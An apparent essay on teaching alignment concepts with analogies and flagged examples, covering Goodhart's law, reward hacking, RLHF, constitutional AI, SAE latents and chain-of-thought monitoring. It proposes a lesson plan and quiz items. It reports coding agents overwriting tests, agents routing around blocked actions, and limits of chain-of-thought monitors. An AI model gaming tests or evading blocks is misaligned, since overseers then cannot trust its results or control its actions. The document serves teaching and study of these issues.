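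One analogy compares blood vessels to household plumbing. It explains resistance well, because resistance depends mainly on how wide the pipe is. But blood vessels stretch, and the heart pumps in beats, so it has to accelerate the blood repeatedly. Both add opposition to flow that plumbing doesn't have. Students tended to ignore this opposition or reinterpret it as resistance, even though most had been taught the full account. They thought, for instance, that a vessel's stretchiness matters only because it changes the vessel's width.

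These students already knew that blood vessels are flexible rather than rigid, but they had failed to work out what follows from that difference. A useful warning therefore has to state the consequence as well as the difference.

Another misconception concerns heart failure. The heart fails because the mechanism that activates its muscle breaks down, and it enlarges as a result. Students, some physicians and some textbooks assumed instead that a failing heart has stretched past the length at which its muscle pulls hardest. A single muscle fibre does weaken when stretched past that length, but a living heart's output rises as it fills with more blood and then levels off without falling.

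People came up with this analogy without being taught it. The two graphs look alike, both involve something called muscle, and the explanation requires no new mechanism. An alignment student who sees a plot in which a proxy score rises while accuracy falls could be tempted to draw an analogy in the same way, whatever caused the fall.

Everyday words used as technical terms can also mislead. Physiologists use "compliance" to mean stretchiness, but students thought of vessels giving way under pressure or obeying orders from the nervous system. Alignment has many such words, including "reward" and "faithful".

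*Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, a later report by Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), describes the error closest to misleading unification. They call it "uniformity of explanation", the assumption that a general principle explains a whole phenomenon when it explains only a small part. Their example is again the curve that relates a muscle fibre's length to its force. Different mechanisms shape different parts of the curve, but students assumed that one cause explained all of it. The claim that every reward hack comes from a bad measure has the same form.

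Such errors may affect practical work. *Conceptual change challenges in medicine during professional development*, by Södervik, Mikkilä-Erdmann and Chi, studied medical students over their first three years. Students with misconceptions about the cardiovascular system were more likely to give lower-level answers when applying their knowledge to a patient. This is only a correlation, and weaker students might well do worse on both.

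The evidence from Spiro and colleagues also has limits. Their 1988 paper takes its examples from several studies with other aims, doesn't report how many students held each misconception, and has no comparison group that learned the same material without the analogy. It is good evidence that warnings can fail, but it doesn't show how often they fail or how many more students would have gone wrong without the warnings.

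### Using several analogies

Spiro and colleagues concluded that a teacher should correct one memorable analogy with another. Their example was muscle contraction, in which tiny arms on one filament pull on another. Teachers often compare the arms to the oars of a rowing crew. This conveys the anatomy but wrongly suggests that all the arms pull at once and that everything moves in one direction.

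The first correction splits the crew in two, with both halves rowing towards the middle. But oars slip through water, while the arms in the muscle attach to something and pull it. A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, shows this and also shows that the muscle can shorten only so far. A woven finger trap, which tightens when someone pulls on it, shows that the muscle can lengthen only so far. A coxswain who calls on some rowers by number shows that only some of the arms need to pull at any moment. Students combine all of these into one image and focus on whichever part is relevant to the question.

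The proposal is plausible, but in 1988 Spiro and colleagues had only informal evidence for it and had not finished formal tests. Using several analogies also gives students more to remember. The researchers expected that introducing familiar images one at a time would keep the amount manageable.

When explaining AI feedback, a teacher could compare amplification with an examiner who marks thousands of scripts from a marking scheme. The examiner applies someone else's standards to more scripts without getting better at the subject.

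### How often teachers state the limits

The best-known procedure for teaching with analogies comes from Glynn and his colleagues, who based it on what expert teachers and authors do. CSUN's *Science Teaching Series* lists its six steps, illustrated here with the comparison of an electric circuit to water in pipes:

1. Introduce the target concept, the circuit.
2. Review the analogue, a loop of pipe with a pump.
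3. Identify the relevant features of both, such as what drives the flow and what hinders it.
4. Map the similarities. The pump corresponds to the battery, and a narrow stretch of pipe to a resistor.
5. State where the analogy fails. Water spills from a cut pipe, but cutting the wire stops the current.
6. Draw conclusions.

Textbook authors rarely take the fifth step, stating an analogy's limits, at least in the one sample with a clear count. Yener (2012), in *A study on analogies presented in high school physics textbooks*, found 50 analogies in four books used in Turkey, and only three (6%) came with a stated limit. One of these compares electrons with water and, as Yener quotes it, warns that electrons don't move exactly as water molecules do. This warning doesn't tell a student which conclusions about water are wrong for electrons. Four physics books are a small sample, and the figure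 could be different elsewhere.

*Playing with a double-edged sword*, a study of university classes and textbooks, found that biochemistry instructors understood how to present analogies but did not plan them, explain them or identify their limits as they should have. Their students liked and remembered the analogies but did not understand what an analogy is. They thought an analogy was any technique that made something easier to understand.

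The later FAR guide (focus, action, reflection) moves most of the work to before class, because its designers had seen even experienced teachers forget steps of earlier procedures while teaching. The teacher works out in advance where the analogy fits and where it doesn't, and in class only has to discuss the likenesses and differences. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* describes how 75 doctoral students at the University of Zurich used the guide to plan lessons between 2018 and 2021. Most used it systematically, and their comments suggested that they had become more aware of the need to discuss where an analogy doesn't fit.

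Some of the analogies in the lesson plans were still hard to follow, or treated objects as having intentions without addressing this. The researchers analysed lesson plans, so the study doesn't show whether students learned more. But it supports writing a flag into the slides instead of relying on the lecturer to remember it.

Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more optimistic about imperfect analogies than Spiro and colleagues. They discuss comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, but Gray and Holyoak think the comparison is still valuable if the instructor recognizes such shortcomings, because it emphasizes the most important relations. This seems right for a first lesson, and Spiro and colleagues don't dispute that use of analogies. They object to what students still believe years later.

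### What comparing cases adds

Researchers have separately studied whether students can use a principle in a new setting. Gick and Holyoak gave people a problem about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some of them had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, because a large force would set off mines on the roads.

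About one person in ten found the solution without the story, and about three in ten found it with the story. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three quarters found it. Most people could therefore apply the idea, but many didn't think to do so without the hint.

In further experiments in 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that adding a statement of the general principle to one story didn't help people solve the tumour problem, but adding it to two stories from different settings helped a great deal. People who described what the two stories had in common often worked out the principle for themselves, and the better their description, the more likely they were to solve the problem. These results support teaching by principle, but not the common lesson plan of one maxim and one example.

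*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combines the results of 57 experiments on comparing cases. On average, students who compared cases learned about half a standard deviation more than students taught in other ways, such as studying cases one at a time. The benefit was larger when teachers asked students to look for similarities and when teachers gave the principle after the comparison instead of before.

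These studies mostly address the failure to apply a useful idea, as in the tumour experiment, whereas students who overgeneralize apply an idea where it doesn't fit. Looking for similarities between two true instances could even make overgeneralization worse, since it draws attention to what the cases share. To prevent it, a teacher would also have to ask students to compare an instance with a close non-example and explain the difference. This exercise combines the comparison research with Tennyson's matched pairs, but neither line of research tested it on principles as loosely worded as Goodhart's law.

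### Stating the error and correcting it

A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains what is right. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives the example of the peregrine falcon. Many people believe it is on the US list of endangered and threatened species, but the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

In a typical experiment, researchers test what people believe about a topic, randomly assign them a refutation text or an ordinary explanatory text, and test them again. Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found that refutation texts had an advantage of g = 0.41 over other learning conditions, where g is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of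 the comparison group.

In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) combined more evidence, with 294 effect sizes from 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, and also found a consistent advantage for refutation text. The advantage did not clearly vary with any of the 26 factors they examined, including the topic and how much longer the refutation text was. This weakens the objection that refutation texts work only because they are longer.

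Danielson and colleagues report that backfire effects, in which mentioning a misconception makes it more familiar and so more believable, are rare and small. A more serious problem for alignment courses is that readers can correct an isolated fact without changing how they think about the subject. For example, someone may learn that a vaccine doesn't cause infertility and understand no more about viruses than before. Most researchers in this area think that changing deeply rooted ideas takes longer and more interactive teaching than one text can provide. A student could likewise learn that overwriting tests is not caused by a bad test, but remain just as likely to misclassify the next reward hack.

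The success of refutation texts is compatible with the failure of warnings among medical students. A refutation text names the mistake and supplies the right explanation, while a warning such as "this analogy isn't perfect" does neither. Also, the experiments on refutation texts compare average scores between groups, often on a single topic, whereas Spiro and colleagues asked what students believed after years of courses. A group can do better on average even if many of its members keep the old idea.

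False beliefs often persist after correction. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of studies with 6,878 participants, found that correcting misinformation had large effects, but that the misinformation still had large effects afterward (0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations). Corrections worked less well when people had first come up with reasons to support the false claim. These studies tested misinformation, so they are only indirect evidence about lessons. Still, it would be unwise to have students argue that every example fits Goodhart's law and wait a week to tell them how the examples depart from it.

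### When to introduce a qualification

Teachers have a good reason to put off qualifications. According to cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, people can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once. A beginner who meets a maxim, four mechanisms and a list of exceptions within ten minutes may not learn any of them. An analogy adds to the load when students first have to learn about the thing it compares the concept to.

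The right amount of help also changes with expertise. Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller (2003) used the term "expertise reversal effect" for a pattern in the experiments they reviewed. Detailed guidance helped novices but was useless or even harmful to more experienced learners, who had to spend effort on things they already knew. Someone new to the subject probably needs the boat example explained before hearing about test files, but a student who has trained a policy with reinforcement learning doesn't.

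Spiro and colleagues accept that introducing complexity too early may confuse learners, but they want teachers to introduce it as soon as learners are ready, because simple early frameworks can interfere with later learning. Feltovich and colleagues observe that introductory courses often aim to cover a lot of material and test whether students can repeat it, on the assumption that deeper understanding will follow, but their medical students often didn't develop that understanding. They recommend spending much more teaching and testing time on the few concepts that are both important and difficult.

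Together, these findings favour one early flag over none or many. A beginner could first see one clear instance of Goodhart's law, such as the long-winded assistant, and then the agent that overwrites its tests, with a sentence explaining that locking the file would prevent this. Both examples should come before the first exercise in which students choose a repair. The regressional and extremal mechanisms can wait for a later lesson. This timing is an inference, because none of the experiments described here compared early flags with late ones.

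### Carrying the findings over to alignment

None of the individual experiments described here tested students of AI safety or machine learning, and none measured how students understand the five pairings. The medical students are the closest match because they were advanced learners studying systems in which several causes produce similar effects, and they had to choose a treatment as well as name the problem.

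The basic error probably carries over to alignment teaching, because researchers have found versions of it in subjects as different as poetry and heart disease. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over, because the 0.41 figure comes mostly from short texts on science topics with a settled answer that a test can score as right or wrong. In alignment, the third part of a refutation, the correct answer, is sometimes missing. For example, a teacher can say that a sparse autoencoder's latents aren't a complete list of a network's features, but nobody can supply the complete list.

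Corrections in alignment also go out of date because models change, while the heart works as it did in 1988. A lecturer who corrected students in 2025 by saying that models need written reasoning for hard problems would have had to revise that correction by late 2026. A correction lasts longer if it includes its conditions, such as "when the task takes more steps than the model can do in one pass".

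Refutation also depends on knowing what students believe. Teachers can guess some of this from the wording of lessons, but the medical researchers found that students' errors weren't always the obvious ones. For example, students knew that vessels were flexible but still got the consequences wrong. Nobody would have guessed this from the plumbing analogy, and it became clear only when someone asked the students to explain.

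## Marking departures in lessons and checking what students learned

An instructor who tests a method against a principle reaches a verdict, such as "intended instance" or "analogy". Students need that verdict marked in the lesson where they will see it while thinking about the example.

### What to put in a flag

A useful flag names the condition that fails, the wrong inference that the example invites, and the evidence with its date. For the coding agent that overwrites its tests, an instructor could write:

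"This agent passed by overwriting the test file, so the tests weren't at fault and writing more of them wouldn't stop it. Making the file read-only would block this method, but as of September 2026 some agents look for another method when one is blocked."

The evidence for the last sentence comes from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It reports, for example, that when the developers of a Qwen coding model blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. It was fair to teach that a read-only file would stop the cheating when agents were simpler, but that statement is now too strong.

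Instructors are most likely to leave out the wrong inference, because they don't make it themselves. In the first year they have to guess it, but after that, students' wrong answers are a better source. The FAR guide's reflection step, which comes after class, is a good time to write those answers down.

A flag should describe both sides of the comparison. "The judge has no assistants" means little to a student who has forgotten that amplification gives the overseer several. In *Instructional Analogies and Conceptual Misrepresentations*, Zook and Di Vesta (1991) taught 193 third-grade pupils about a new topic, some of them through an analogy. Pupils who learned by analogy drew more wrong conclusions from irrelevant details. When the lesson spelled out the limits on both systems, they drew fewer wrong conclusions from parts of the familiar system that conflicted with the new one. These results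 may not carry over to university students, but describing both sides takes little effort.

### Choosing the verb

Each of the four verdicts has a suitable verb. "Is" suits a full instance, and lets students apply all of the principle's predictions and remedies. "Is, when" suits an instance that depends on stated conditions, which belong in the same sentence because students may copy down only that sentence. "Was designed as" suits an intended instance. This wording stays true even if the method fails, because it is a claim about the developers, and "developers designed it as" makes that clearer.

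"Resembles" suits an analogy, but it needs an "in that" clause saying how the methods are alike, since any two methods are alike in some way. Close resemblances need the most care. According to *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies*, an analogy between things with many superficial similarities can cause more trouble than one between things that seem to have nothing in common. AI feedback and amplification both involve models judging models in a training loop, so a student told only that they are similar will probably assume they have more in common than they do.

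### Before, beside or after

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) compared the three placements directly, though with news headlines instead of lessons. In two experiments with 2,683 participants in total, people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A week later everyone rated the headlines again without tags. Compared with no tags, tags shown afterwards reduced misclassification by 25.3% and tags shown alongside reduced it by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand increased it by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the other.

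Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag works better as feedback on a judgement the reader has already made. Brod (2021), in *Predicting as a learning strategy*, gives a similar reason for asking students to predict an answer before they see it. A wrong prediction makes the right answer surprising, so students pay more attention to it. People also tend to correct errors they were confident about more readily than errors they were unsure of. But Brod discusses only simple facts and definitions, and sets aside the deeper changes in understanding that alignment courses often aim for.

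In a live class, flagging the main departure will probably work best just a few minutes after students make a prediction, before they have built up reasons for a wrong answer.

 

In slides, handouts and textbooks, the flag should sit beside the example, because readers may open them at any page and never reach a correction in the next chapter. A warning about terminology works well before the example. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* recommends keeping "reward hacking" for misspecified-reward exploitation and calling the other phenomenon the term is used for "task gaming". An instructor who follows this advice should say so at the start, since many of the assigned readings won't use the terms this way.

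Flagging some examples may also lead students to assume that the rest are full instances of the principle. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes a similar "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some false headlines make untagged ones seem more accurate. A short label on each unflagged example, such as "checked: meets all the conditions" or "not checked", removes the ambiguity.

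### The five sentences rewritten

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Reward hacking is Goodhart's law." | "A reward hack is a Goodhart effect when the score tracked quality until training pushed on it. Other hacks come from bugs, tampering or training data, and a better score may not fix those." |
| "The reward model has learned human values." | "Developers designed the reward model as a measure of what people value. It predicts which of two answers these labellers would choose, so a higher score doesn't prove that an answer is better for everyone it affects." |
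| "AI feedback is amplification." | "AI feedback resembles amplification in that models help to supervise a model. The judge normally has no assistants, so don't expect it to judge work that it couldn't judge alone." |
| "These latents are the network's true features." | "A latent is a feature of the network when tests show that it fires with the property and that changing it changes the output as predicted. Even then, its silence doesn't prove that the property is absent." |
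| "Monitoring a chain of thought is interpretability." | "Reading a chain of thought is monitoring. It is also interpretability when the model needs the text, uses words in their ordinary sense, and responds to edits as expected. As of December 2026 models need the text for fewer tasks, so a harmless chain of thought doesn't prove harmless behaviour." |

The new sentences are longer, and a lecturer won't want to say all of them aloud. The first half of each can go in the lecture and the whole sentence on the slide. The evidence behind them fits in a one-page table that students can keep:

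| Principle | Example and verdict | What fits | What departs | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law: a measure stops being good once it becomes a target | Reward hacks as a group: instance under stated conditions | Long-winded answers, where length tracked quality until training pushed on it | Bugs, tampering, and cheating learned from text or from honest examples | For a single hack, training records that show whether the score ever tracked quality |
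| A higher score means an answer better serves what a group cares about | RLHF reward model: intended instance | People's choices are evidence of their values | Labels omit reasons and strength of feeling, and the base model adds its own biases | Scores that match separately measured benefit on new prompts, including for minorities |
| Amplification makes the overseer more capable than the model it trains | Constitutional AI: analogy | Models do part of the supervising | The judge compares whole answers without help | A version in which the judge gets help and outperforms the model it trains |
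| A latent matches a property that the network represents and uses | A full set of SAE latents: intended instance | Some latents pass tests by intervention | Latents miss cases, and the set changes with size and random seed | A set that passes those tests, reappears in new training runs and leaves little unexplained |
| Interpretability identifies the computation that produced an output | Chain-of-thought monitoring: instance under stated conditions | On hard enough tasks, some of the computation passes through the text | The text can omit the cause, and easier tasks don't need it | Tests of whether a current model needs the text and responds to edits as expected |

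### A 50-minute lesson on reward hacking

This proposed lesson plan is for students who already know how RLHF works. Nobody has tested it in a classroom. The principle on the board is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces behaviour that the reward function scores highly but the developers did not want.

The first 10 minutes cover a clear instance, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that the user-selectable "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Students can calculate that Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward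 meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing those words higher.

OpenAI doesn't call this reward hacking, but Rogero does, and it meets the definition on the board. The example is also harmless and easy to remember. It needs a separate flag to show that the habit spread beyond the situation that produced it, since mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward didn't apply.

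From **minute 10 to minute 17**, the instructor presents a near non-example, the set-up of *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, without revealing the result yet. In it, GPT-4o-mini was trained only on honest answers, without the prompt that had encouraged it to cheat. As in the first case, developers are training a model and don't want it to pick up a bad habit, but here they reinforce only answers they want.

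**From minute 17 to minute 23**, each student writes down whether they expect the trained model to cheat less often than the original, equally often or more often, with a reason and a confidence from 50% to 100%. They then compare reasons with a neighbour. Many will presumably expect less cheating.

From minute 23 to minute 31, the instructor reveals that the model cheated more often and shows this flag: "Every answer in this training set was honest, so correcting the labels couldn't have helped. The reasoning before the answers, which often discussed passing the tests, probably caused the cheating. This is a 2025 result from one coding setting, and the researchers doubt that it explains why frontier models cheat."

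The researchers also report that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on nothing but cheats. A commenter objected that the comparison is unfair because the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating. A model trained that way could learn to cheat only when told to. That claim is better left off the slide and used if a student asks how big the effect was.

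In minutes 31–45, pairs of students choose at least one of four remedies for each case: change the reward, filter the training data, make the test files read-only, or keep the original prompt during training. They also say what they would measure to find out whether their choice worked.

In the goblin case, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It needed to do both because developers had reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it still overused the words, and OpenAI added an instruction against them to its coding tool. In the honest-answers case, students could choose to keep the prompt, which reduced cheating in the experiment, or to filter the reasoning, which the researchers hadn't tried. Read-only files help in neither case because nobody tampered with anything,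 but students who have memorized that remedy may choose it anyway.

A remedy can also reduce cheating by making the model worse at its task. *Steering RL Training* compares remedies in a training environment with a loophole, and uses a model trained without the loophole as its standard. A successful remedy has to do at least as well as that model on both cheating and performance, so pairs who propose to measure only cheating have given an incomplete answer.

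**45–50 minutes: an exit question.** Students answer one of the questions below on paper, alone.

### Questions that a slogan can't answer

"Explain how this example illustrates Goodhart's law" is a poor test because the wording reveals that the principle applies. Students should have to decide whether it does, using cases whose superficial features don't reveal the answer.

Psychologists have used card sorting to test whether people classify by principle or by surface features. *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models* describes cards that Rottman and colleagues wrote to vary in both subject, such as biology or economics, and causal structure, such as a chain of causes or a common cause. People could sensibly sort the cards by either one, so their piles showed which they had noticed.

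An alignment version of the card-sorting exercise could use nine cards, pairing each of three causes (a faulty reward, write access to the score, and imitation of training text) with each of three settings (a chatbot, a coding agent and a game). A student who puts all the coding agents together has sorted by setting, and will probably choose remedies by setting too.

The cases in these four questions are invented.

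1. Which of these are misspecified-reward exploitation? (a) A chatbot apologizes in every reply after training against a reward model that overrates apologies. (b) A chatbot apologizes in every reply after imitating customer-service transcripts, with no reward. (c) A training script crashes on empty files and records a pass, and a coding agent learns to submit empty files. (d) A coding agent overwrites a user's tests, although its training never rewarded cheating.

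The correct answers are (a) and (c). In (c) the cause is a bug, but training still rewarded the unwanted behaviour. In (b) there was no reward to exploit, and (d) is task gaming.

2. A model writes 100 answers and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score equals quality. What happens to the average quality of the kept answer if the model writes 1,000 answers instead? What if a bug adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, at random?

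The correct answer is that quality rises from about 2.5 to 3.2 without the bug but falls from about 2.3 to 1.4 with it. It falls because the chance that at least one answer gets the bonus rises from 10% to 63%. Students only need to give the directions of change and the reason.

3. An AI judge chooses between two summaries of a long report. It can read the summaries but not the report, and it often prefers the one with factual errors. Would you give it a more precise principle, collect more of its judgements, or have assistants check each section against the source and report back?

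The answer is to have assistants check the sections, because the judge lacks information and the other options don't supply any. A more precise principle would help if the judge had the facts but applied the wrong standard.

4. A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought catches 80% of its cheating on a task that the model can't do without writing. Developers switch to a model that can do the task without writing. Does the 80% still apply?

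Answer: They can't assume so. The new model may still write down what it intends to do, but it no longer has to work through the task in text. They should repeat the test on the new model and also check its actions.

Someone who knows only the popular version of Goodhart's law might get half of question 2 right but has no way to choose between the options in the other questions.

### Scoring two opposite errors

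A total score hides whether a student overgeneralizes or makes the opposite error of rejecting true instances, as in this invented example of three students who each sorted ten instances and ten non-instances:

| Student | Instances accepted | Non-instances accepted | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Chloe | 6 | 4 | 12 |

Ana overgeneralizes and needs more near non-examples. Ben rejects most true instances and needs to see more varied examples. Chloe makes both errors equally often, so she should probably review the conditions.

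The same two columns show whether a lesson worked. Suppose that before a lesson full of warnings, a class on average accepts nine of the ten instances and six of the ten non-instances, and that afterwards it accepts six and three. An instructor who counted only the non-instances would see the errors halve. But the average number of correct answers is 13 out of 20 both times, because students have become more suspicious of instances and non-instances alike.

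This problem arose in research on Bad News, an online game that teaches players to spot manipulative news. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that a later reanalysis separated players' general tendency to doubt headlines from their ability to tell true ones from false ones. In all but two cases, the game had increased doubt without improving that ability.

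One of the two exceptions was a study in India that gave every participant the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets for about half of them, and found no improvement. An instructor who tests a class before and after a lesson should likewise use two versions of the test and start half the class on each.

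The mix of cases in a test also matters. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game raised ratings of true items when a test had equal numbers of true and false items, but not when most were false. Equal numbers are a sensible default, and teachers shouldn't tell students the split.

Seabrooke and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 7 instead of yes-or-no answers. From these, an instructor can calculate the chance that a randomly chosen instance is rated higher than a randomly chosen non-instance, counting ties as half. A student who guesses scores about 0.5 and one who separates the cases perfectly scores 1, however cautious either is. For a class of 20 and a short quiz, the two columns are probably enough.

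### How flags fail

The most common bad flag is a vague caution, such as "this analogy isn't perfect". In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) gave one group of their 1,012 US participants general advice, such as being sceptical of information. A second group got specific advice on spotting AI-generated images, such as looking for garbled text, and a third got no advice. Everyone then rated headlines from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

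| Advice | Belief in false headlines | Belief in real headlines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| General | 3.84 | 4.42 |
| Specific | 3.62 | 4.40 |

General advice lowered belief in both kinds of headline by about half a point and didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell them apart. Specific advice improved that ability slightly but also made people doubt real headlines, so even a precise flag should come with true instances for students to accept.

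A lesson can also have so many flags that students lose sight of the principle. If every sentence about long-windedness has a note on labeller disagreement, base-model bias and the shape of the error distribution, students may conclude that Goodhart's law explains nothing. A departure deserves a flag if it would change a prediction or a remedy that students have to give in the course. The others can go in the instructor's notes. If most of the examples under a heading still need flags, the heading is wrong. For example, "ways to score well without doing the task" may be a better heading than "Goodhart's law".

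Flags also go out of date. An instructor might say that the CoastRunners boat found its trick by trial and error and had no idea it was cheating. That is true of the boat, but students could assume it is true of reward hacking in general. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought, so the instructor needs to date the flag and include the words "this system".

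### When to review a flag

Every flag should have a note with the date of the last check and the result that would overturn the flag. The result has to be specific enough to search for, which "Revise if new evidence appears" is not. A useful note for the boat example would be "Checked December 2026. Overturned by training records showing that the boat completed more of the course early in training than later." Such records would make the boat evidence for a rise and fall in true performance.

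How often to check depends on the kind of claim:

- A mathematical claim, such as the fact that comparisons within a prompt leave a constant undetermined, needs checking only if the method or the wording of the principle changes.
- A claim about a past event, such as what the boat did, needs checking when someone publishes new records.
- A claim about what current models can do needs checking before every term. If nobody has checked it, the instructor should put it in the past tense, with the name of the model.

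Sometimes a check turns up conflicting results. Rogero lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though GPT models were the exception in one and Claude models in the other. Rogero also lists a third study that found the opposite. A flag that relies on either trend should read "unknown" until the studies can be reconciled.

When a flag changes, the instructor also has to correct the summary table and the answer key. Otherwise, students who have kept up with the research will lose marks on the quiz.
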